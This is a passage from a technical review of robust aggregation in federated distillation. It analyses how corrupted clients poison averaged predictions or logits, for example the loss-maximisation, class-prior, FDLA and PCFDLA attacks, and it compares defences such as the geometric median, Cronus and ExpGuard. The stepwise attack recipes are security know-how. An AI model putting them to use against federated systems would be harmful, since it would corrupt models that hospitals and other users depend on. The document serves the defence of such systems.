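| 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

One or two corrupted clients can therefore do damage only on inputs where the honest clients are unsure. When nearly half the clients are corrupted, they can override all but very confident honest predictions.

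The server can't compute the honest lead without knowing which clients are honest, but it can compute the lead in the overall mean, to which corrupted clients can contribute at most α. So if the top class leads every other class by more than α, it must also be the top class in the honest clients' mean (own derivation). An operator who fears that one hospital in ten is corrupted can therefore take the top label of any X-ray with a lead above 0.1 as the label the honest hospitals alone would have produced, and could send the rest to a radiologist.

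All of this assumes equal weights. In the earlier example, FedOL's weighting by confidence could give one corrupted client in ten 45 percent of the weight. That client would have as much influence over that input as nine out of twenty equally weighted clients, and could overturn an honest lead of up to 0.82.

Disagreement among the clients matters, as does the top class's lead. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that combines clients' predictions to answer queries but does not train a model on them. The paper shows that two almost identical averages can have different top classes. For example, (0.5 − ε, 0.5, ε) and (0.5, 0.5 − ε, ε) become arbitrarily close as ε shrinks, but the second class leads in one and the first class leads in the other. The server can therefore give the wrong answer even when the combined prediction is guaranteed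 to be nearly right.

Their theorem concerns the trimmed mean. Write $\sigma_x$ for the spread of the clients' uncorrupted predictions on input $x$, taken for the class on which they differ most. With $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$, the trimmed mean keeps the top class of the uncorrupted average whenever that class leads by at least

$$\frac{2\sigma_x\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} \;+\; 2\sigma_x\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$$

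With one corrupted client in twenty, the required lead is about $1.7\,\sigma_x$, which many inputs should have. With nine in twenty, it is about $35\,\sigma_x$ (own arithmetic). Because a lead cannot exceed 1, the guarantee for nine in twenty applies only where the clients' probabilities differ by less than about 0.03.

The central model may still classify an input correctly when its label has been flipped, because the model learns from thousands of public inputs at once and neighbouring inputs may have correct labels. But it learns the whole list of probabilities, so false votes can distort what it learns even where the top class stays the same. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm a given number of flipped labels does.

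### Raw scores remove the limit

Everything so far depends on the server averaging probabilities. If it averages logits instead, the protection disappears, because a logit can be any number. If one of twenty clients sends a logit of 1,000 for a class, it adds 50 to the mean logit for that class.

In a two-class example, nineteen honest clients give the right class a score of 8 and the wrong class a score of 2, while a twentieth client sends scores of 0 and 1,000. The mean scores are then 7.6 and 51.9, and applying softmax to them gives the wrong class a probability of practically 1. If the server instead applies softmax to each client's scores before averaging, the wrong class gets a probability of only about 5 percent (own arithmetic).

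With logits, the corrupted fraction affects how large the false scores have to be, but it no longer limits what an attacker can achieve. In this example the honest lead is 6, so one corrupted client in twenty has to send a lead of more than 19 × 6 = 114 for the wrong class to overturn it. The margin rule has no counterpart for logits, because large enough false scores can overturn even a very confident honest majority.

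Applying softmax to each client's logits before any averaging protects the server. The server loses this protection if it averages the logarithms of the probabilities that clients send. Up to rescaling, averaging either these logarithms or the original logits and then applying softmax is the same as multiplying the $n$ clients' probabilities together and taking the $n$-th root. One client can then rule out the correct class by giving it a probability extremely close to zero.

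The simplest version of FedOL uses the unsafe order. The full method compares the central model with each client separately, which avoids the problem if each client's scores pass through softmax first. In FedEEC, neighbouring nodes exchange logits, so each receiving node has to apply softmax itself.

Papers don't always make clear which quantity the clients send. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as raw, unnormalised scores. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "logits (softmax outputs)", although logits and softmax outputs are different quantities with very different security. An operator who adopts a published design should check the code to see which one it uses.

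### Attacks with nearly half the clients corrupted

A corrupted client that sends random labels uses little of its influence over an average of probabilities. Roux and colleagues designed two attacks that use more of it. In both, the corrupted clients work together and see the honest clients' predictions before sending their own. In practice they might not need to see them, because when all clients' data come from the same distribution, as here, the attackers could train honest models and use those to estimate what the others will send.

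In the loss-maximisation attack, corrupted clients send predictions that push the server's target as far as possible from the mean of the honest clients' predictions, as measured by the server's loss function. To do this, every corrupted client assigns probability 1 for each public image to the class that the honest clients give the lowest probability.

The loss is convex in the attackers' prediction, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible predictions, where a single class has all the probability. Suppose the attackers choose class $j$, to which the honest mean gives probability $y_j$. The cross-entropy between the honest mean and the poisoned target is then a constant minus

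$$y_j \log\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,y_j}\right)$$

This term measures how much the false votes overlap with honest clients' predictions. It is smallest when $y_j$ is smallest, so the attackers' best choice is to vote for the class with the least support from honest clients.

The class-prior attack uses knowledge of how classes relate. The attackers run a pretrained model on the public set and compute the covariance between its class probabilities. Classes that tend to receive probability on the same images, such as cats and dogs, count as similar. For each image, the corrupted clients find the honest clients' top class and put probability 1 on the class least similar to it. In an example from Roux and colleagues, the corrupted clients label a ship as a dog. The researchers concede that a real attacker may not have a suitable pretrained model, but they use one to find out how strong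 the attack can get. They suggest that an attacker could use the central model from an earlier round instead.

The table gives the central model's accuracy in percent when the server takes the plain mean and nine of 20 clients are corrupted. Clothing1M contains about a million clothing photographs in 14 classes.

| Data set | No attack | Random labels | Loss-maximisation | Class-prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
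| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| Clothing1M | 69.0 | 69.4 | 40.3 | 33.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the loss-maximisation attack reduced accuracy from 66.8 to 41.8 percent. That test is less realistic because the clients' private images also served as the public set. Each figure is an average over two runs, and the runs behind the 73.4 percent on CIFAR-10 differed widely, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

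The central model loses between 14 and 35 points under the better attacks, compared with three or less under random labels, although all three attacks use the same number of corrupted clients and send messages of the same form. A likely reason is that the better attacks use more consistent false labels. Under the class-prior attack, every ship gets the same false label, so the central model can learn to associate ships with dogs as it learns any other association. The class that honest clients rate least likely probably varies more from one ship to another, and random labels vary completely. Roux and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the order of the results in all three rows.

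Bounded predictions therefore do not make the plain mean safe when nearly half the clients are corrupted. They do prevent total collapse, at least in these tests, where even the worst accuracy, 33.7 percent on Clothing1M, is well above the 7 percent expected from guessing among 14 classes. ExpGuard, a defence from the same paper, recovers most of the lost accuracy under both attacks.

Both attacks could also work against FedAvg, since a corrupted client can compute a gradient from the false predictions and send it. But many attacks on parameters, such as reversing the sign of an update, have no equivalent for predictions because the result would not be a list of probabilities.

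### Earlier attacks on logits

Two attacks published in 2024, FDLA and its successor PCFDLA, target systems without a central model. Each client trains its own network, sends its logits to the server, and learns from the average the server returns. The results show how false predictions spread between clients' models, but they are weaker evidence about a large model that learns from small ones.

In FDLA, which Tang and colleagues introduced, a corrupted client rearranges the scores for each image. The top class receives the lowest score, and every other class moves up one place. If the client's model ranks a photograph as cat, then dog, then deer, the altered scores rank dog first, deer second and cat last. The client sends the same numbers in a different order, so their scale looks normal.

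Tang and colleagues tested this with 5, 10 or 15 corrupted clients out of 50. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, average accuracy fell from 78.7 percent to 71.1, 65.3 and 58.2, respectively. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 52.5 percent to 49.0, 44.8 and 39.6. With a second method, FedCache, in which the server stores clients' predictions, the largest losses were 12 percentage points on SVHN and 14 on CIFAR-10.

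These losses probably overstate the attack, because the averages cover all 50 clients, including the corrupted ones. If the honest clients had lost nothing and the corrupted clients' own models had fallen to 10 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing, the SVHN averages would have been 71.8, 65.0 and 58.1 percent (own arithmetic), almost the same as the reported figures. The losses are also suspect because sending only zeros, which should mislead no one, did about as much damage as FDLA, and slightly more on SVHN with 15 corrupted clients.

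The follow-up paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured the honest clients separately and found that FDLA barely affected them. On SVHN with the first method, their accuracy was 66.5 percent without an attack and 65.7, 67.7 and 68.5 percent under FDLA. The corrupted clients' own models also stayed fairly accurate in the follow-up, so the two papers may have trained them differently.

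The new attack in that paper, PCFDLA, exploits the lack of any limit on logits. The corrupted client sends a score of $+S$ for the class its model ranks second and $-S$ for every other class, where the attacker chooses $S$ in advance. The client alters only what it uploads and continues to train its own model on correct knowledge, so its model can always identify the most plausible wrong answer. The table shows the honest clients' average accuracy in percent.

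| Data set and method | No attack | 5 of 50 corrupted | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard distillation | 66.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| SVHN, FedCache | 44.3 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, standard distillation | 56.1 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FedCache | 53.0 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| CINIC-10, standard distillation | 53.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 32.1 |
| CINIC-10, FedCache | 49.4 | 36.1 | 34.8 | 28.0 |

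Honest clients lost 3 to 13 points of accuracy when 10 percent of clients were corrupted, and 15 to 28 points when 30 percent were. Accuracy fell further as $S$ increased, as expected when the server averages unbounded scores. On CIFAR-10, the clients' models mistook cats for deer in 10,620 of 50,000 predictions after the attack, up from 5,014.

Individual entries are somewhat uncertain. In the first row, ten corrupted clients did more harm than fifteen, which suggests considerable random variation, and Tang and colleagues give no standard deviations. The accuracy without an attack also differs by 12 points between the two papers, even though both use the same data and method.

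Mixing architectures did not protect honest clients in a test with FedCache on SVHN. With 10 of 50 clients corrupted, the honest clients lost 16 points when all used the same network and 20 points when they used three different ones. There is little other evidence on poisoning between different architectures, and this test included only client models, not a larger central model.

Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, start from the observation that a list of scores carries two kinds of information: which class comes first, and which classes resemble each other. Reversing the sign of every score destroys the first kind but leaves the second, because classes with similar scores still have similar scores. Their attack destroys both in four steps:

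1. The attacker trains a classifier on public data and averages its logits for each class.
2. For each class, it sorts the average scores into three groups: most likely, likely and least likely.
3. It swaps scores between groups at random, 500 times, and keeps the swaps that leave the groups more mixed. It then makes sure that the highest score ends up where the lowest one was. This gives a fixed rearrangement for each class.
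4. In every round, the corrupted clients apply the rearrangement to their logits and multiply the result by a factor greater than 1.

Yu and colleagues tested this attack on three distillation methods using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with up to 30 percent of clients corrupted. At 30 percent, it reduced accuracy substantially in all three methods, and more than flipping labels or adding a vector of similar size did. One method, DS-FL, withstood the attack at 10 and 20 percent, which they attribute to a step that sharpens the averaged predictions. Honest clients rarely disagree on a task as easy as MNIST, so the attack might need fewer corrupted clients on a harder task.

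FedDF lost the least of the three designs, and it was the only one for which Yu and colleagues measured a central model. They credit its use of softmax and its distillation on the server. Softmax can be only part of the explanation, because FedDF applies it after averaging. The central model always learns from valid probabilities, but one client with large scores can still decide which class comes first. In FedMD, the least protected of the three, clients learn to match the averaged raw scores directly, so inflated scores reach them in full.

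### One or two corrupted clients

The few results with one or two corrupted clients are the most relevant to the ten hospitals. In the starkest, FedAvg collapsed when two of 20 clients sent noise. For logits, Tang and colleagues ran one test with two of ten clients corrupted, using FedCache on SVHN. PCFDLA reduced the honest clients' accuracy from 65.6 to 57.2 percent, while FDLA, random scores and zeros each left it slightly higher than without an attack.

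For averaged probabilities, the published figures for the two stronger attacks of Roux and colleagues all come from tests with nine corrupted clients in twenty. These figures should not be scaled down in proportion to estimate the effect of fewer corrupted clients. The gradient bound shrinks in proportion to α, but the number of labels that flip depends on how many public inputs have only a small margin between the honest clients' top label and the next, which varies by task.

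The most effective false class probably also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose nine honest hospitals on average give an X-ray 50 percent for pneumonia, 40 percent for heart failure and 10 percent for healthy. If a tenth, corrupted hospital follows the loss-maximisation attack and puts all its probability on healthy, the average for healthy rises to 19 percent and pneumonia stays first at 45. If it chooses the runner-up instead, as in PCFDLA, heart failure rises to 46 percent and becomes the top label (own arithmetic). Making healthy the top label would take three corrupted hospitals out of ten.

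Attackers who control only a few clients can therefore flip the most labels by voting for the most plausible wrong class. Once they control nearly half the clients, they can flip most labels to almost any class, so they can choose the most damaging one. Tests of the loss-maximisation attack with one or two malicious clients would tend to make averaged probabilities look safer than they are, unless the tests also included votes for the most plausible wrong class.

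## Robust aggregation applied to predictions

As with parameters, a server that collects predictions can replace their average with a robust rule, even when the clients use different architectures.

The server still has to decide what to treat as one vector. In FedOL, each client sends 100 numbers for each of 5,000 photographs, or 500,000 in total. That is far more than the 12,840 parameters in Wu and colleagues' device network, so a rule applied to the whole upload would run into the problem of high dimension again. A server that aggregates each photograph separately handles only 100 numbers at a time, but it ignores whether a client with a strange answer for one photograph also gave strange answers for others.

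### Medians that are not probabilities

The coordinate-wise median of several probability vectors may not sum to 1, in which case it is not a probability vector. Suppose three hospitals are each certain of a different diagnosis and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is (0, 0, 0). The sum can also be too large. The median of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1.5. Roux and colleagues give a milder example, in which the median of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1) is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which sums to 0.9.

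The obvious fix is to divide by the sum, which turns the last result into (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). Rescaling never changes the order of the classes, so a server that only wants the top class, like the one Dhasade and colleagues study, can skip it. A server that trains a central model on the whole list needs more care, because rescaling fails on (0, 0, 0) and magnifies tiny differences when the sum is close to zero. For example, if three hospitals are each nearly certain of a different diagnosis and send (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the median is (0.02, 0.01, 0.02). Rescaling turns this into (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), although the three hospitals' average gives each diagnosis about a third.

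A safer repair is to replace the result with the nearest probability vector, which here means adding the same amount to every entry. The last example then becomes (0.34, 0.33, 0.34), and (0, 0, 0) becomes an even split. Probability vectors form a convex set that contains the honest clients' average, so this step never moves the result further from that average, and any error guarantee the median had still holds (own derivation).

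The server could also leave the median as it is. If the entries sum to $s$, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the central model's logits is

$$s\,h - Y = s\left(h - \frac{Y}{s}\right)$$

where $h$ is the central model's prediction and $Y$ the median (own derivation). This is the gradient for the rescaled median, multiplied by $s$. The three nearly certain hospitals would produce a target with a weight of only 0.05, and (0, 0, 0) would drop out of training altogether. That seems a reasonable way to treat an X-ray on which nobody agrees. So the coordinate-wise median can work for predictions, although it still ignores how the entries of a list depend on each other.

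### The geometric median

Roux and colleagues avoid the problem by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' predictions $Y_i$:

$$g = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert Y_i - y \rVert$$

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the predictions, so a distant prediction pulls on it harder than a near one. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, so every prediction pulls equally hard, however far away it is. It is always a weighted average of the predictions and therefore a valid probability vector.

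For the three hospitals that each chose a different diagnosis, the geometric median gives each diagnosis a probability of one third. In Roux and colleagues' example, the geometric median is about (0.70, 0.18, 0.12), compared with (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) for the mean (own arithmetic). If the third hospital is corrupted, it has raised the probability of its false diagnosis from 10 percent to 12 percent under the geometric median and to 40 percent under the mean.

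When more than half of the clients send exactly the same list, the geometric median equals that list. If nine honest hospitals all answer 50 percent pneumonia, 40 percent heart failure and 10 percent healthy, a tenth hospital cannot change the geometric median, but by answering 100 percent heart failure it could make heart failure the top diagnosis in the mean. But if five of nine honest hospitals send one list and four send another, the geometric median equals the list sent by the five, and the central model gets no information about the disagreement.

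How well the rule protects the server depends on how closely the honest clients agree. Let $r$ be the average distance of the honest predictions from their own mean $Y_H$. No point has a smaller total distance to the predictions than $g$, and from this and the triangle inequality it follows that

$$\lVert g - Y_H \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\; r$$

The plain mean of probabilities can be off by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$. The table compares the two limits (own derivation and arithmetic).

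| Corrupted clients | Largest error of the mean | Largest error of the geometric median | Geometric median has the better guarantee if $r$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.07 | 2.1 $r$ | 0.03 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.14 | 2.3 $r$ | 0.06 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.28 | 2.7 $r$ | 0.11 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.42 | 3.5 $r$ | 0.12 |
| 9 of 20 | 0.64 | 11 $r$ | 0.06 |

Two hospitals that predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) agree fairly well, and each prediction is 0.07 from their mean. If one client in ten is corrupted, that much disagreement is enough to give the plain mean a better worst-case guarantee than the geometric median. The geometric median often does much better than its worst case, but an operator who expects only one corrupted hospital in ten has little theoretical reason to give up the mean.

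The geometric median has no closed-form solution, but it can be computed fast enough to be practical. Roux and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per round to compute it for 100,000 images with ten classes, and 0.77 seconds for a million images with 14 classes.

### How Cronus filters predictions

Cronus, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2019, discards suspicious predictions and averages the rest. It relies on the fact that corrupted clients who want to move the average have to pull in a common direction, which stretches the cloud of predictions that way. The server handles each public input separately:

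1. It computes the average of the clients' predictions and their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in every direction.
2. It finds the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it outputs the average and moves on to the next input.
4. Otherwise it measures how far each prediction lies from the average along that direction. It draws a random cutoff between zero and the largest of these distances, discards every prediction at or beyond the cutoff, and returns to step 1.

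The random draw favours high cutoffs, and the average cutoff is two thirds of the largest distance. Suppose four honest hospitals send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a fifth sends (0, 0, 1). The average is (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), and the direction of greatest variance runs from the honest group to the fifth hospital. Along this direction, the fifth hospital is 0.93 from the average and the others are less than 0.3 from it (own arithmetic). Most cutoffs therefore remove only the fifth hospital, and the remaining four average to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

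Chang and colleagues print the threshold as 9, which suits data scaled so that honest values have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The variance of probability vectors can never exceed 0.5 in any direction, so on unscaled predictions the procedure as printed would stop at once and return the plain mean (own arithmetic). To use this threshold, the server would have to divide the predictions by the honest clients' spread, which is unknown and varies from one X-ray to the next.

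Chang and colleagues' experiments avoid this difficulty because they use a simpler filter, with no threshold or random cutoff. The server twice removes a fixed share of the predictions, equal to half the assumed corrupted fraction. If nearly half the clients may be corrupted, it discards about a quarter of the predictions and then about another quarter, whether or not anyone has attacked.

### How many clients the guarantee needs

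The theorem behind Cronus concerns the randomised procedure. Write ε for the corrupted fraction, $d$ for the number of classes and σ for the largest spread of honest predictions in any direction. With probability 9/10, the result lies within

$$O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

of the true mean, provided that the number of clients is of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\,\log d$$

Cronus's error does not grow with $d$, unlike the median's $O(\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{d})$. But $d$ is small when clients send predictions, so this advantage is smaller than it would be with parameters. Ignoring constants, the median has the smaller error whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d$. In a ten-class task with one corrupted client in twenty, the formulas give 0.16σ for the median and 0.22σ for Cronus. With nine in twenty, they give 1.42σ for the median and 0.67σ for Cronus (own arithmetic).

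The probability of 9/10 applies to each public input separately, so with 10,000 public inputs, the theorem allows the procedure to miss its error bound on 1,000 of them on average.

The requirement on the number of clients is harder to meet. The table shows the formula's values for ε = 0.25, using natural logarithms (own arithmetic). The theorem includes an unknown constant factor, so the true numbers could be several times larger or smaller.

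| What each client sends | Length $d$ | Clients required, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for 3 diagnoses | 3 | 13 |
| Probabilities for 10 classes | 10 | 92 |
| Probabilities for 100 classes | 100 | 1,800 |
| Parameters of the smallest network in Wu and colleagues' tests | 12,840 | 490,000 |
| Probabilities for a 150,000-word vocabulary | 150,000 | 7 million |

Sending predictions instead of parameters reduces the number of clients needed for a classifier. Chang and colleagues calculate that on their four data sets, the same guarantee for parameters would take between 120,000 and about a million times as many clients. The last row shows that this fails for a language model. The model chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, so its prediction for one position in a text is longer than the parameter list of a tiny network, and no realistic federation has seven million participants.

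Even for ordinary classifiers, the guarantee requires more clients than most designs have. Chang and colleagues write that Cronus offers tight guarantees with only a dozen or so participants. For ten classes and a quarter of clients corrupted, that would hold only if the unknown constant were below about 0.13. Their own experiments are evidence about a simplified filter, and on two of the four data sets they used fewer clients than the formula suggests. The experiments had 16 to 32 honest clients and nearly as many corrupted ones. CIFAR-10 had 31 clients in all, while the formula gives 48 for the corrupted fraction used. Purchase, with 100 classes, also had 31, while the formula gives about 950. SVHN and MNIST, with 63 and 55 clients, were above the 47 or so that the formula gives (own arithmetic).

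### Cronus in tests

They are encouraging as evidence of that kind. Chang and colleagues corrupted just under half of the clients and tried several attacks, including label flipping and "little is enough". The table shows accuracy in percent, with the most damaging attack in the last column.

| Data set | Each client alone | FedAvg, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
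| SVHN | 87.5 | 95.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | 92.8 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Purchase | 76.3 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Cronus loses at most 2.1 points under attack. One passage in the paper gives losses of 4.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for Purchase, but this conflicts with the paper's table and introduction. Bulyan, applied to parameters, fell to 75.6 percent on CIFAR-10 with only four corrupted clients and to 15.5 percent on SVHN with nine.

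The two middle columns show that, without any attack, Cronus is 8.3 points less accurate than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and between 1.5 and 4.8 points less accurate elsewhere. Switching from FedAvg to Cronus lowers accuracy more than the attacks then do. Most of the loss from switching probably comes from the way clients share knowledge, and little from the filter. When Roux and colleagues added the same kind of filter to FedDistill, accuracy without attack changed by no more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

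The small losses under attack are also limited evidence of how a central model would perform, because Cronus has no central model. In every round, each client trains its own network on its private data and on the public set with the aggregated labels. An honest client's correct private labels therefore repeatedly counteract errors in the aggregated labels. A central model that learns only from the public set lacks this correction, and it loses far more under the attacks that Roux and colleagues designed specifically for predictions.

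Clients in Cronus can use different architectures. In a test on Purchase without attackers, 16 clients with a mix of four architectures averaged 89.3 percent accuracy, while groups with a single architecture reached 88.4 to 89.6 percent. Chang and colleagues did not test mixed architectures under attack.

### Scoring clients over the whole public set

Cronus evaluates every client separately on each public input. This works well when few clients are corrupted, because the average then lies close to the honest group. With one corrupted client in ten, a false prediction is nine times as far from the average as the centre of the honest group is. With nine in twenty, the average lies almost halfway between the two groups, with the false predictions 55% of the gap away and the honest centre 45%. An honest prediction that is just a tenth of the gap further from the average than the honest centre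 then looks as suspicious as a false one (own arithmetic).

ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, collects this weak evidence over many inputs. On one photograph, an honest client may well look worse than a corrupted one. Over the 90,000 public images they use for CINIC-10, such chance deviations mostly cancel out, and the difference between 55 and 45 remains. In each round the server proceeds as follows:

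1. For each public input $x$, it finds the direction $v(x)$ in which the clients' predictions vary most, as Cronus does.
2. It measures how far each client $i$ lies from the average along that direction, and adds these distances up over the public set to get the client's score $s_i$.
3. It multiplies the client's weight $p_i$ from the previous round by $e^{-s_i}$.
4. It averages the predictions with the new weights and trains the central model on the result.

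In symbols, with $\bar{Y}(x)$ for the plain average,

$$s_i = \sum_{x} \big|\langle v(x),\; Y_i(x) - \bar{Y}(x)\rangle\big|, \qquad p_i \leftarrow p_i\, e^{-s_i}$$

All clients start with equal weights. The server updates the weights before averaging, so a client that behaves well for several rounds and then attacks loses weight in the round it attacks. The method also does not require the number of corrupted clients as an input, whereas the trimmed mean, Krum and Cronus do.

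The exponential makes the weights very sensitive to the scale of the scores. If one client lies on average just 0.001 further out than another, its score is 90 higher after 90,000 images, and its weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{90}$ relative to the other client's (own arithmetic). If the formula were applied as written, the server would follow a single client from the first round on. That would probably have reduced accuracy considerably even without an attack, and the tests show no such loss, so Roux and colleagues' software presumably rescales the scores. Anyone who implements ExpGuard from the formula would have to find a suitable scale.

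ExpGuard needs clients that keep the same identity and return in later rounds. An attacker who can register new clients gets a clean record with each one. A one-shot design such as FedOL has no record, although the server can still add up scores over the public set. In EFFEKT, only ten of 100 clients take part in each round, so each client's record builds up slowly.

### Defended accuracy with nine of twenty clients corrupted

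Roux and colleagues compared the three defences in FedDistill. Nine of the 20 clients were corrupted, and the clients and server all used the same architecture. The table shows the central model's accuracy in percent.

| Data set and attack | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, no attack | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| CINIC-10, loss-maximisation | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| CINIC-10, class-prior | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |
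| CIFAR-10, no attack | 87.0 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10, loss-maximisation | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, class-prior | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| Clothing1M, loss-maximisation | 58.3 | 61.4 | 68.3 |
| Clothing1M, class-prior | 58.4 | 43.9 | 68.5 |

Every rule does better than the plain mean, whose accuracy falls to 45.9 percent under the class-prior attack on CINIC-10. In every row, ExpGuard comes within about three points of the accuracy without an attack. The much simpler geometric median beats Cronus in five of the six rows with an attack. Some of the differences are uncertain because each figure is an average over two runs. The standard deviation is 5.2 points for the geometric median under the class-prior attack on CINIC-10, and 12.9 points for Cronus under the same attack on Clothing1M.

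ExpGuard combines the filter's way of scoring clients with weights that carry over between rounds. To separate the two, Roux and colleagues also combined the weights with the mean, the geometric median and Cronus. On CINIC-10 under the class-prior attack, the weights made little difference. The mean reaches 45.8 percent with them and 45.9 without, the geometric median 71.9 and 71.2, and Cronus 66.1 and 65.9, although the paper says the weights significantly improve all of these rules. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to interpret because they include an accuracy of 2.3 percent, well below guessing. Judging by CINIC-10, ExpGuard's advantage seems to depend on the filter's scores, and a client's record over past rounds probably contributes little by itself. This is encouraging for one-shot designs, which can compute the scores but have no past rounds.

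Attacks that stay close to the honest predictions remove much of the defences' advantage. The next table gives the accuracies under such versions of the two attacks, again with nine of 20 clients corrupted.

| Data set and attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, loss-maximisation | 75.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| CINIC-10, class-prior | 74.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 72.9 |
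| CIFAR-10, loss-maximisation | 84.8 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, class-prior | 85.0 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Clothing1M, class-prior | 63.4 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

Here the plain mean does best in every row. Slightly falsified predictions do little harm to an average, whereas a rule that ignores some predictions may drop honest ones and keep false ones. The geometric median and Cronus score five to nine points lower than the plain mean, and ExpGuard one to six points lower.

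No rule is therefore best against every attack, and an operator has to decide which failure would be worse. ExpGuard's lowest accuracy in the tables is 72.9 percent on CINIC-10 and 83.2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.8 and 78.0 percent for the geometric median, 65.9 and 74.5 percent for Cronus, and 45.9 and 68.4 percent for the plain mean. (Roux and colleagues list 77.3 percent as Cronus's worst result on CIFAR-10, but their own figure for the ordinary class-prior attack is lower.) If nearly half the clients might be corrupted, ExpGuard is the best choice of the four. The choice is less clear for one or two corrupted clients in twenty, because Roux and colleagues found that their attacks do little harm to the plain mean when so few clients are corrupted.

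### A trained aggregator

The server can also learn how to combine predictions. Dhasade and colleagues train a small neural network to identify the right class from all clients' predictions for one input. They treat false predictions as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. During training, they replace the predictions of random groups of clients with misleading ones and train the network to classify the input correctly despite them.

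Training the network on every possible group of corrupted clients could be slow. With 17 clients, four of them corrupted, there are 2,380 possible groups, and 24 times as many if order matters (own arithmetic). The network is therefore a DeepSet, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. In practice, training on a small sample of the groups is enough. When the server answers a query, it combines the network with a trimmed mean.

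The table shows accuracy in percent under the worst of five attacks, with 4 of 17 clients corrupted. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Aggregator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet alone | 46.0 | 47.4 | 76.4 |
| With trimmed mean | 47.0 | 67.0 | 76.7 |
| With adversarial training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 76.7 |
| With both | 51.4 | 68.0 | 77.5 |

On CIFAR-100, either addition alone brings most of the improvement. On AG-News, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Dhasade and colleagues report gains of 4.7 to 22.2 points over other aggregation methods.

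Unlike ExpGuard, this method allows the set of corrupted clients to change from one query to the next, so it would suit a one-shot design. But it needs labelled examples that represent all clients' data, which a university without scans would not have. The tests measure only how well the server answers queries. A server could use the same answers as labels to train a central model, but it is unknown how much of the gain would remain after that step.

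### Comparing outputs, averaging parameters

The most recent work, *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), uses outputs only to decide which clients to trust. It gives each client a fingerprint, a small table of how the client's model responds to artificial inputs. The client starts with ten random patterns per class and adjusts each one to maximize its model's logit for that class. It then records the model's average logits for each class's patterns. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers, however large the model. The server selects clients by running Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan on the fingerprints, then aggregates the selected clients' parameters in the usual way.

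Comparing fingerprints requires no public dataset, and for the largest model tested it involves 100 numbers instead of 4.9 million. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the three rules resisted every attack when applied to fingerprints that they resisted when applied to parameters. Tijani and colleagues also compared the two on identical updates under a backdoor attack, and found that fingerprints worked almost exactly as well as full parameter lists for ranking corrupted clients.

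Chang and colleagues argue for Cronus on the grounds that honest models agree more closely in their predictions than in their parameters, which should make false contributions easier to spot. In LiBRA's tests, however, outputs were only about as informative as parameters. The attacks were different, and all clients had similar data and the same architecture, so the tests covered ordinary federated learning, not transfer from small models to a larger one.

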